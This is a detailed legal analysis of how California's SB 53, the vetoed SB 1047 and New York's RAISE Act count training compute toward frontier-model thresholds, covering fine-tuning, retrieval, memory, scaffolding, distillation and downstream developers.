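In theory, later training could take a model out of this category. A developer that retrained a general model only on chip design might argue that it had redesigned the model for a single purpose. The argument would be weak if the model could still be adapted to other work. Even if it couldn't, the original training data would have been broad.

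A foundation model is a frontier model if it was "trained using" more than 10^26 operations in total, counted over the whole of training. The committee's September analysis mistakenly describes SB 1047's threshold as operations "per second", a speed that would require about 100 billion H800 chips. The act counts operations regardless of their precision, so training with 8-bit numbers to save time and money does not lower a developer's total.

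A developer could double its model's score on every programming test without bringing it closer to the compute threshold, or cross the threshold through a long training run that didn't improve the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have understood the definitions this way, since it explained that the Department of Technology could recommend adding "criteria based on model capabilities" to them.

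### Adding up a developer's own training

The second paragraph of the frontier-model definition contains the cumulative rule. The total must include the computing for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

The rule sets no minimum size for a modification and no date after which modifications stop counting. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations in January, then spends 2 × 10^24 operations each month updating its weights with recent data and user feedback. After five updates, the June version totals exactly 10^26 operations and is not a frontier model, because the total must be greater than 10^26. The July version reaches 1.02 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, although each update used only 2 percent of the threshold.

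The versions from January to June probably stay outside the definition, even if a customer still runs one after the July update. The compute for that update was not used to train them, and the reference to a "preceding foundation model" suggests that an updated model and its predecessor are different models.

The total is harder to determine when a developer makes several versions of one base model. A developer might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and make five specialised versions, spending 10^25 operations on each. On the better reading, each version's total is 9 × 10^25, because the total is supposed to measure the computing used to train a particular model, and work on one version does not train the others. A literal reading could instead add all five modifications to the base, since the developer applied each of them to the same preceding model, giving 1.3 × 10^26. If the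 developer then averaged the weights of all five versions into one model, as some developers do, that model's total would be 1.3 × 10^26 because all the training would have contributed to it.

The act does not define "material". The word "other" in "other material modifications" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material, so a developer probably has to count all the computing used for both. A developer could argue that a trivial fine-tune is not material, but it takes so little computing that excluding it would matter only for a model already very close to the threshold.

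For anything else, a court would have to decide what makes a modification material. A natural answer is that it significantly changes what the model can do or how dangerous it is. Capability would then help determine which modifications count toward the total, but the total would still be a number of computing operations. A tool that greatly changed what the model could do would add almost nothing to the total if adding the tool took almost no computing.

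Published summaries add little to the statute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) repeats the list almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the total as cumulative compute from initial training and "subsequent fine-tuning or modifications", omitting the word "material". Neither passage addresses retrieval, memory or scaffolding, and no court appears to have interpreted the phrase.

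### Whether documents, notes and tools count

One can argue from the statute's text that "other material modifications" means only other changes to the weights or, more broadly, that it also includes retrieval, memory and scaffolding.

The words "trained using" support the narrow reading. The cumulative rule is for calculating the amount of computing used to train a model, and connecting a trained model to a search index does not train it. The act also defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that "is adjusted through training", so the Legislature evidently meant training in the ordinary engineering sense.

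The named items also all affect the model's weights. An original training run sets them, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change them. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind, a principle lawyers call *ejusdem generis*. A document store differs in kind from a fine-tune because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Elsewhere in SB 53, the California Legislature distinguished between modifying a model and connecting it to software. Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The last item would be unnecessary if combining a model with software were a way of modifying it. The definition of catastrophic risk makes the same distinction by excluding harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially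 contribute to the harm. This exclusion makes sense only if the model and the software are separate things.

This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the categories in the definition of "deploy" overlap. Anyone who combines a model with software, for example, is also using it. The drafters may have wanted to cover every kind of release, whether or not the categories were distinct.

Supporters of the broad reading can point to the word "system". If an artificial intelligence model is a system, then adding a permanent memory or a set of tools modifies it in the everyday sense. They can also point out that the cumulative rule refers to "computing for" the modifications, not to training, and that the verb "include" can bring in things the basic definition would miss.

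The act's provisions on theft and tampering refer expressly to modification of "the model weights", while the cumulative rule refers to modifications of a foundation model. A lawyer could argue that the Legislature knew how to limit a provision to the weights and chose not to in the cumulative rule. The likely reply is that the security provisions mention weights because those are the files an intruder would steal or alter, and that the drafters had no reason to repeat the word in a rule about training.

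Courts also try to give every word some effect, so "other material modifications" must add something to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This gives the broad reading only limited support, because the phrase would still add something if it covered only other ways of changing weights. A developer can resume the original broad training on new text, attach and train a component that lets the model read images, merge two models, or remove parts of a network and retrain what is left. Engineers would disagree about whether several of these are fine-tuning, and a catch-all phrase means the Legislature doesn't have to settle the terminology.

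The act ends with an instruction to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". One purpose, stated in the findings, is to track the frontier of AI, and a product that outperforms every frontier model because of its tools is arguably at the frontier. But the same finding mentions avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, and in another the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may someday need further legislation. A court could reasonably conclude that the Legislature knew it was leaving some dangerous models out.

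The broad reading would also be hard to apply. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must seek ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training begins whether they are covered. Those criteria, which appear in AGORA's copy of the act, govern future recommendations, not the meaning of the present definition. Still, it would be strange for a Legislature that wanted these qualities to have written a definition under which a model's status could depend on how many notes it had saved. The narrow reading is better, mainly because of the words "trained using" and the contents of the list.

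### What a vetoed bill can prove

SB 1047 seems to offer an easy way to settle whether giving a model access to tools or data, or combining it with other software, counts under SB 53. It defined post-training modification to include these additions. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 does not use the term. He and his colleagues could have copied the wording if they had wanted the additions to count.

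California courts pursue the Legislature's intention "if possible", under a provision of the state's Code of Civil Procedure quoted in California State Archives' *Legislative Resources*. According to an earlier decision quoted in Cetient's copy of the court opinion *California Teachers Assn v San Diego Community College District*, official committee reports can help in interpreting a statute, but the views of individual legislators "are of little help". Wiener's remark that the new bill was consistent with SB 1047 is an individual legislator's view, and in any case he was talking about the 10^26 threshold.

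The committee's analysis should carry more weight. It states that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047" as well as the EU's AI Act and the working group's report, and it calls the new bill much narrower than SB 1047. It is therefore reasonable to consult SB 1047. But the analysis does not discuss the cumulative rule, and its summary of the frontier model definition mentions only the 10^26 threshold.

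This omission also limits what anyone can infer from the July analysis, whose summary doesn't mention a cumulative rule either. The Legislature may have added the rule after July, or the committee's staff may have thought it too minor to summarise both times. A deliberate deletion of the words "access to tools or data" from one of SB 53's own drafts would be much better evidence than their absence from the final text.

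The drafters of SB 53 may have omitted the term because they decided that tools and data should not count, or simply because they no longer needed it. SB 1047 had used it mainly to describe what developers had to test for and which copies they had to answer for, and SB 53 dropped most of those duties. The governor's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not help to choose between these explanations, because they did not concern the bill's definition of modification.

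Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* cites California decisions that used governors' signing messages as evidence of what a law meant. The veto message for SB 1047, a different bill from an earlier legislative session, is much further removed from the meaning of SB 53. SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 did not amend it or repeal any part of it. The vetoed bill does show that suitable wording was available and that its author knew about it. That gives the narrow reading some support, but it would not outweigh contrary text in SB 53.

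### One model worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, meaning the parameters used for each token, on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

The model is 2.8 × 10^25 operations short of the threshold. The developer then uses 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The model is now a frontier model on either reading, because the act explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward the total.

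Even in this simple case, the total depends on whether the developer counts the computing used to generate attempts. The statute's wording favours including it, because the developer must count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires attempts to score. If the developer uses every attempt in an update, 3 × 10^25 operations cover about 9.4 trillion tokens of attempts, and a quarter of those operations go into generating them. A developer that counted only the updates would arrive at 2.25 × 10^25 operations for the reinforcement learning and 9.45 × 10^25 overall, and could claim to be under the threshold.

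Suppose the developer skips the reinforcement learning and builds a retrieval system instead. A small network with 10^9 parameters processes 10^12 tokens of documents and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the system can find passages with similar meanings. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^21 operations, which adds little to the total even on the broad reading. The developer would have to embed 1.4 × 10^16 tokens to reach the threshold, over 450 times as much text as it used to train the model.

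Scaffolding gives a similar result. Writing the software takes a negligible number of operations, but the developer might test it by running the model on a million trial jobs of a million tokens each. The main model uses 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so the tests would take 8 × 10^23 operations, or about 3 percent of the remaining gap. Even if the scaffolding counts as a modification, it is doubtful that the tests count as computing "for" it.

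| Work by the developer | Operations | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training on 3 × 10^13 tokens | 7.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Embedding 10^12 tokens of documents | 2 × 10^21 | Does not count | Counts |
| Testing scaffolding on a million jobs | 8 × 10^23 | Does not count | Arguable |
| Running the model on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens to write memories | 2.8 × 10^25 | Does not count | Arguable |

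Memory is the only addition that could plausibly use enough computing to matter. The model itself writes the notes, using 8 × 10^11 operations for every token it reads or writes, so it would reach 10^26 operations after about 3.5 × 10^13 tokens. That is more text than the developer used in training, but a popular service could process that much. If the model reads a 10,000-token conversation for each 500-token note, it would need to write about 3.3 billion notes. A service that saved 100 million notes a day would reach that number in just over a month.

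Each customer's notes would improve only that customer's sessions, so the model could become a frontier model without being more capable for anyone than it was the week before. The developer could not predict when this would happen, because it would depend on how much people used the product. A supporter of the broad reading could avoid these problems by counting only the computing used to build the memory feature and treating note-writing as ordinary use. But building the feature takes very little computing, so the broad reading would then have almost no practical effect here.

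If the developer instead trained the model on notes the model had saved, the compute used would plainly count as fine-tuning. Training on 10^11 tokens of notes would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, which is less than 1 percent of the gap.

### Synthetic training data

The largest uncertainty in the total may be whether it includes computing used to produce the training text. Developers increasingly use existing models to write, rewrite and grade this text. Suppose a third of the 3 × 10^13 training tokens in the example came from another model of the same size, and the developer kept only one generated token in four. Generating the necessary 4 × 10^13 tokens would take 3.2 × 10^25 operations. If that computing counts, the total rises from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold without any later modification.

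The act has no rule on whether computing used to generate training text counts. A regulator could argue that this computing was "for the original training run", since the developer generated the text only to train on it. The developer could answer that it was preparing a data set, as it would by collecting and cleaning web pages, and that no operation changed the new model's weights until training began. The words "trained using" fit the developer's argument a little better, while "computing for" fits the regulator's.

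The comparison with reinforcement learning makes it harder to exclude all the computing used to generate synthetic data. A developer can have a model attempt a million problems, keep the correct solutions, and fine-tune the model on them. The computing used for the attempts counts if the developer calls the procedure reinforcement learning, but if it calls the solutions a synthetic data set and the last step fine-tuning, it can argue that only the last step counts. A sensible rule would count the same computing whatever the developer calls the procedure, but no provision of the act requires this.

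Distillation raises a related problem. If a developer trains a new, smaller model from scratch on a frontier model's outputs, the frontier model's own training compute probably does not carry over. The developer has not modified the frontier model, so that model is hard to call a "preceding foundation model" of the smaller one. Whether the compute used to generate the outputs counts is open to the same dispute as for other synthetic data. The working group had warned that distillation and synthetic data would complicate the accounting. Arnold and Bernardo also acknowledged open questions about who should measure compute and how, but they expected most developers, unlike the one in this example, to be far enough from any threshold that the answers would not matter.

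### The same developer under SB 1047

SB 1047 would not have covered this developer's model before the reinforcement learning, because its training compute of 7.2 × 10^25 operations was below the threshold. Adding a retrieval system, saved notes or scaffolding could not have changed that.

Whether the model was covered after the reinforcement learning would have been less certain than it is under SB 53. The 3 × 10^25 operations would not have counted as fine-tuning of a covered model, so the model would have qualified only if a court added them to the original training. Even then, the training would have had to cost over $100 million. The model would have been covered if every 10^26 operations cost $100 million, for a total of $102 million, but not if they cost $70 million, for a total of about $71 million.

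If the model did qualify, connecting it to a document store would have produced a covered model derivative under SB 1047, and the developer's safety protocol would have had to address the risks of such additions. Under SB 53, connecting a frontier model to a document store does not change its classification.

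## SB 53 and systems built on another company's model

Most companies that sell AI products did not train the models they use. They send requests to a model on its developer's servers, or download one whose weights the developer has published. When such a company improves the model, its duties under SB 53 depend on whether the improved model is a frontier model and, separately, whether the company is a frontier developer. The act's duties fall on frontier developers, so a company can make a frontier model without having any duties for it.

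### Whose computing counts

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use," enough computing on that model to meet the technical specifications for a frontier model. Those specifications include the 10^26 threshold and the cumulative rule, which counts the computing for the original run plus the computing for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

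The word "applies" limits the later changes that count to those the developer makes itself. If someone else downloads a model and fine-tunes it, the computing they use isn't added to the total for the copy on the original developer's servers. But SB 53 refers to "a preceding foundation model", not "its preceding foundation model", so the developer making the changes need not have trained the earlier model. The phrase "the developer applies" can't cover the original training run, because an original run isn't a change to a preceding model. The total for a fine-tuned model therefore seems to include the original run, no matter who paid for it, which would make a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model a frontier model too.

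It is less clear whether the company that did the fine-tuning is a frontier developer. On one reading, it is one only if its own computing passes the threshold. On the other, the computing used in the original run also counts toward its total, because the specifications it must meet include the cumulative rule. Under this second reading, a hobbyist who spent fifty cents fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model would be a frontier developer.

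The words "the person has used" favour the own-compute reading. A company that downloads weights benefits from another company's computing, but it is a stretch to say that it used that computing to train the model. The inheritance reading would also make "has used" redundant, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would satisfy it automatically. "Intends to use" would still have an effect, since it covers a developer whose training has only just begun and whose model isn't yet a frontier model.

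In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or plans to, and has "access to the level of compute required". Having access to that much compute is a looser test than using it, but the committee was clearly thinking of companies with computing on that scale, which few fine-tuners have. The act also directs the Department of Technology to recommend a definition that covers developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". This concerns future definitions, but it suggests that the Legislature did not think everyone who makes a frontier model is at the frontier.

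Another, more practical objection to the inheritance reading is that a fine-tuner often can't find out how much computing the original training run took. Developers must publish a frontier model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. A company could therefore become a frontier developer without any way of knowing it. The inheritance reading could also cover a large number of developers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) reported in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama. If Meta had trained the original models past the threshold, everyone who had fine-tuned one would have been a frontier developer under this reading.

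The best argument for inheritance is the gap that opens without it. Say one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company trains it for another 6 × 10^25. The result has a total of 1.2 × 10^26 and looks like a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it. (One could avoid this odd result by insisting that "the developer" must be the party that carried out the original run. The total would then stop at 6 × 10^25, and there would be no frontier model at all. The public would be no better informed.)

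Before SB 53 took its present form, Pistillo and Villalobos described a similar loophole, in which a developer fine-tunes a model below the threshold instead of training a bigger one from scratch. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. By their estimate, 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement that one can reliably tell from noise. Such a rule would cover the second company above but not the hobbyist. SB 53 has no minimum for fine-tuning, however, so a court could not easily adopt this rule by interpreting the statute.

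The own-compute reading is better because the act addresses whose computing counts in its definition of frontier developer, and that definition refers to what "the person" has used. This reading does leave a gap, but a court could close it only by giving those words almost no effect.

The choice of reading matters much more for a large company in another business than for a small company, because the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Under the inheritance reading, a bank with $600 million in annual revenue that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would be a large frontier developer, since the revenue test does not require any of the money to come from AI. The bank would owe the act's full set of duties and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

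### What lawyers have published

Little published legal commentary covers downstream parties (anyone other than the original developer who fine-tunes a model or builds a system on it), and most of it does not discuss the statutory wording that matters here. Orrick refers to modifications "applied to the model" without saying who applies them. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. Taken literally, this would include the original training run of a model the company had downloaded, which leads to the inheritance reading. But the guide's definition of a frontier developer omits the clause about how much computing power the person has used, so it is hard to treat the advice as a considered view of that clause.

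The National Law Review's July 2026 overview, *California's SB 53*, omits the same clause. It recommends a threshold analysis for companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models, although deploying another company's model does not make a company a frontier developer. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) is also broad, advising companies that "substantially modify" large models, or work in partnership with their developers, to treat SB 53 as a priority. This is sensible caution for a law firm, since checking is a small burden for a client, but it is not an argument about what the statute means.

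Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) says that SB 53 regulates companies that develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That description leaves open whether fine-tuning such a model counts as developing one.

### Affiliates share revenue but not compute

SB 53 combines affiliated companies only when measuring revenue. A frontier developer is large if it had over $500 million in revenue "together with its affiliates", meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A small frontier developer inside a high-revenue group therefore counts as large. A minority investor's revenue counts toward a startup's total only if the investor controls the startup.

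The definition of frontier developer does not mention affiliates. Courts usually assume that a difference in wording between neighbouring definitions is deliberate, so on the text alone, each company's compute is counted separately.

A corporate group could try to exploit the own-compute reading by splitting training between subsidiaries. One subsidiary might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and pass it to another, which would use 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The model's total would reach 1.2 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary would be a frontier developer on that reading. The second would be one on the inheritance reading.

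The Attorney General could reply that the parent company planned and paid for both runs and so used all the computing itself, through its subsidiaries. That is a good argument if the parent really did direct the work, and courts sometimes look past corporate divisions that exist only to evade a law. SB 1047 would have made the case easier because it defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert" and directed courts to disregard corporate formalities in some cases where affiliates had arranged themselves to avoid liability. SB 53 does not define "person" and gives courts no such direction.

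Dividing training among subsidiaries becomes awkward for the largest models. A group would need at least five subsidiaries to keep each one's share of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations from passing the threshold, and it would have to explain why five companies trained the same model in succession.

### Three companies that build on someone else's model

The table applies the own-compute reading to three cases, assuming that none of the companies has trained another model above the threshold. The SB 1047 results use an assumed price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, which is the ratio in the bill's main thresholds.

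| What the downstream company does | Frontier developer under SB 53 | Developer under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds memory and scaffolding to a frontier model that it reaches through an interface | Original developer only | Original developer only |
| Fine-tunes an open-weight model of 2 × 10^26 operations with 10^24 of its own | Original developer only | Original developer only |
| Uses scaffolding to bring an open-weight model of 5 × 10^25 operations up to frontier performance | Nobody | Nobody |

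A startup that adds memory and scaffolding to another company's model has not trained anything, no matter how many requests its customers send to the model. Even if a court treated saved notes and tool loops as material modifications and counted the original training run's compute toward the startup, the startup would still not have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Under SB 1047, its product would have been a covered model derivative, and the duties for it would have fallen on the original developer.

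The answer is a little less clear if the startup also fine-tunes the model through the interface. Some developers let customers upload examples, which the developer's servers then use to adjust the weights, so the developer does the computing for a change the customer chose. On the own-compute reading, the startup would stay below the threshold even if this computing counted as its own, because these jobs are tiny by comparison.

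The fine-tuning company in the second case does far more work. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, 10^24 operations would cover training on about 417 billion tokens and cost around $1 million, but that is still only half a percent of the computing used in the original run. The new model's total is 2.01 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model, but the company has used only 1 percent of the computing it would need to be a frontier developer. Under the inheritance reading, the company would be a frontier developer.

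SB 1047 would not have regulated this company as a developer either, since a fine-tuner became a developer only by using 3 × 10^25 operations and spending $10 million. The bill's definition of a derivative had a gap for cheap fine-tunes, so the modified model would have qualified only as a copy combined with other software. Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the bill gives a simpler account, in which the original developer is responsible for fine-tunes costing under $10 million.

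SB 53 may treat a fine-tuner differently if it is already a frontier developer because of another model. A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the provision does not say that the developer must have trained the existing model. A leading lab that fine-tuned a rival's published weights and released the result would therefore probably have to report on it, while a smaller company that did the same work would not. Taken literally, the provision would also cover a lab whose cloud business only sold access to a rival's new model. The Legislature probably did not intend this, and a court could limit the duty to models the lab had trained or modified.

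Neither California bill would cover the third company or the developer whose model it used. The model has half the training compute it would need to be a frontier model, and scaffolding does not train it further. Counting the original training run toward the company's total would not change this, because that run is below the threshold. If a court also counted the compute used to build the scaffolding, the company would exceed the threshold only if it used more than 5 × 10^25 operations on that work. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, that means more than 62 million trial jobs of a million tokens each. SB 1047 would not have applied because a derivative had to start from a covered model.

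A company in this position might not need an unusual improvement to catch up with larger models. Its model has a quarter of the training compute of the one in the second case. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute to produce answers can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They recommended that regulators account for compute at the time of use, but SB 53 does not. Their paper lists scaffolding among techniques that improve a finished model but gives no estimate for it.

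The incident-reporting rules help little in the third case. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models, but neither company here is a frontier developer. The public may also report critical safety incidents. But the act's definition of these incidents refers to frontier models throughout, so it is unclear how even the voluntary reports would work.

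### What the original developer still answers for

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, including for combination with other software. Giving startups access through an interface counts as deployment, as does publishing the weights. There is an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, such as access for outside testers. The original developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The developer does not have to publish another report each time a customer launches a product, because the launch is not a deployment by the original developer.

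What other people build with a model can still matter to the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through one of several listed kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Deployment includes offering the model for combination with other software, so a large frontier developer can't dismiss a foreseeable risk just because a customer would supply the tools.

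The act excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Suppose a customer connects the model to a program that scans networks for weaknesses. The model materially contributes if it writes the code that breaks in, but not if the scanner does everything and the model only formats the results. The exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it confirms that using outside software is not a defence by itself.

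SB 53 is less clear about cases where the model does the damaging work but a much weaker one could have done it equally well. SB 1047's exclusion concerned whether the model had contributed to the other software's ability to cause harm, which supported comparing it with a weaker model. SB 53 refers only to the model's contribution to the harm. A developer could argue that a contribution isn't material if it made no difference, but SB 53's wording gives that argument less support.

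A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident in the startup's product clearly pertains to the original developer's model, which was running on the developer's own servers. If the incident involves a copy that someone else has downloaded and fine-tuned, the developer could argue that the modified model is no longer "its" model. That argument is risky because "pertaining to" is broad, especially if the original model's abilities caused the harm.

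In this respect SB 53 may reach further than SB 1047, which required reports only about the covered model and derivatives that the developer controlled. SB 53 doesn't limit reports to models the developer controls, but its reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and it doesn't require developers to monitor downloaded copies. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, explained that developers would not be penalized for failing to report incidents they couldn't have known about, such as misuse of an open-source model. The enacted wording leads to the same result.

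In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked lawmakers to specify that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They argued that accountability would otherwise become muddled. The act has no such exemption, but this is only weak evidence that lawmakers rejected the idea, because the letter responded to the last amendments, made on 5 September.

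The larger difference from SB 1047 is in testing. That bill expressly required the original developer to test for the risks of derivatives and post-training modifications, including modifications by other people. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish how it assesses dangerous capabilities and to follow what it has published, but does not require it to test the model with other people's tools or after other people have fine-tuned it.

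Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain why it is hard to choose who should do this work. They define a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or scaffolds another party's model. Such a developer can increase risk by accident, when a legitimate improvement also makes the model more useful for causing harm. The original developer can't predict every modification, while the downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to recognize the dangers its changes create. Regulating downstream developers directly would also affect a huge and varied group, including individuals and small firms.

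For these reasons, Williams and colleagues recommend starting with the original developer. They propose that rules for original developers include some requirements to reduce the risks of downstream modification, and that lawmakers be ready to add narrow duties for downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They write mainly about the EU and the UK, but the proposal is also relevant to California's choice. SB 1047 came closer to it than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a large developer that promises in its framework to test each model with outside tools must do so, but one that tests only the model by itself, and says so openly, has probably complied.

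## New York's RAISE Act, from the 2025 bill to the 2026 text

New York's frontier AI law began as a bill much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Its early versions required developers to test what other people could turn a model into, and they treated some small models as frontier models because they had been distilled from larger ones. The text that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops both provisions and uses California's definition of a frontier model, but it also defines "person", which SB 53 does not, and lets a state office write rules.

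### What the 2025 protocol had to test

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025. That version, published by the New York State Senate, required a "large developer" to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to explain how the developer tested whether the model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another foundation model in a way that would produce "critical risk".

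As under SB 1047, retrieval, memory and scaffolding involved other software, so developers had to account for them in the tests, no matter who might add them. A developer that planned to sell access to a bare model would still have had to consider what customers could build around it.

According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), both houses passed a revised version on 12 June 2025. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the testing requirement but replaced "critical risk", which the March bill did not define, with an increased risk of "critical harm". Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

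The June text added a test of whether the model would become more dangerous if someone ran it "with increased computational resources". This addressed gains from longer reasoning or repeated attempts at a task, which training compute doesn't measure. SB 53 has no such requirement. But the June text also narrowed "another foundation model" to "another frontier model", so developers no longer had to test specifically whether their model could help someone build a small but dangerous one.

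Lawmakers also made it harder to blame a developer for what other people did with its model. Under the March bill, harm inflicted by someone else counted if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, those activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The other person's conduct also had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of them that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. A company that published its model's weights could have argued that a criminal's particular fine-tune, though possible, was not a probable consequence of publishing them.

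MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists four things Bores originally wanted from AI companies: a safety plan, an outside review of it, protection for employees who raise concerns, and disclosure of major security incidents. The June text had no outside review or employee protection. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's summary from December 2025, still lists an annual independent audit, but only the March bill required one.

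### The distillation clause

The June text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a model that met those thresholds, at a compute cost of over $5 million.

Distillation can give a small model much of what a larger one learned in a far longer training run, so the small model can do more than its own training compute suggests. At the bill's ratio of $100 million to 10^26 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, or a twentieth of the threshold. At Denain and Wu's highest price, the same $5 million buys less than a hundredth of the threshold.

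The March bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost. A lab that had already spent enough to be a large developer would have had duties for every small model it distilled this way. The $5 million floor excluded the cheapest distilled models. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of a larger model's output takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations, which would cost about $18,000 at the same ratio of $100 million per 10^26 operations.

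The distillation clause had little effect on companies that distilled other companies' models. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, and would have needed 17 such projects to pass the spending test. DWT's summary lists the distillation test alongside the $100 million test, which might wrongly suggest that meeting either one made a company a large developer.

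Several details of the definition left room for avoidance:

- Distillation had to be a "supervised learning technique". A developer could have argued that reinforcement learning, with the larger model scoring the smaller one's attempts, was something else.
- The new model had to be smaller than the old one and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model that had learned only the larger one's chemistry might not have qualified.
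- The source had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds itself. A model distilled from a distilled model was therefore outside the clause, unless its training had also used the first model's outputs.

The cost test was also unclear. The March bill counted the compute used in "training a model", while the June text counted only the "final training run". Lawmakers probably wanted to exclude failed experiments, but read literally, the phrase could also exclude the compute used to generate the training text with the larger model, or even the smaller model's original training if the distillation came later as a separate run. A company that spent $8 million generating text and $3 million training on it could have claimed to be under the floor.

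The clause also applied only to training. Training a smaller model on a million answers collected from a frontier model is distillation. The clause would not have applied if a company instead put those answers in a document store for the smaller model to search, if the smaller model saved them as notes, or if a tool let it pass hard questions to the frontier model. The protocol's tests might have covered these arrangements as misuse of the frontier model or as its combination with other software, but the smaller model would not have become a frontier model.

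### From the December approval to the March amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, the same date BillTrack50 (2025) lists for her approval memo. In the memo, as quoted by Berman and Oberfield, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the negotiated law would require incident reports for both big and small models. The final text requires these reports from frontier developers of any size, but only for frontier models.

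Gounardes introduced the replacement in the Senate on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March by a literal count. The distillation clause may therefore have been in force for eight days before the replacement moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

The table compares the provisions on changes to a model in the two earlier versions and in the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

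| Provision | March 2025 | June 2025 | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main definition of a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Express rule counting later training | No | No | Yes |
| Distilled models | Included at any cost | Included above $5 million | No special rule |
| Required tests for modification and added software | Yes | Yes | No |
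| Required tests with more computing at run time | No | Yes | No |
| Annual review must account for changed capabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on deployment that creates unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buyer of all rights in a model takes over its duties | Yes | Yes | No |

The new definition is broader in some ways. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would cost $84 million. The June text would have excluded that model, but the 2026 text includes it. The express rule on later training also makes clear that a developer must add the compute from its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total.

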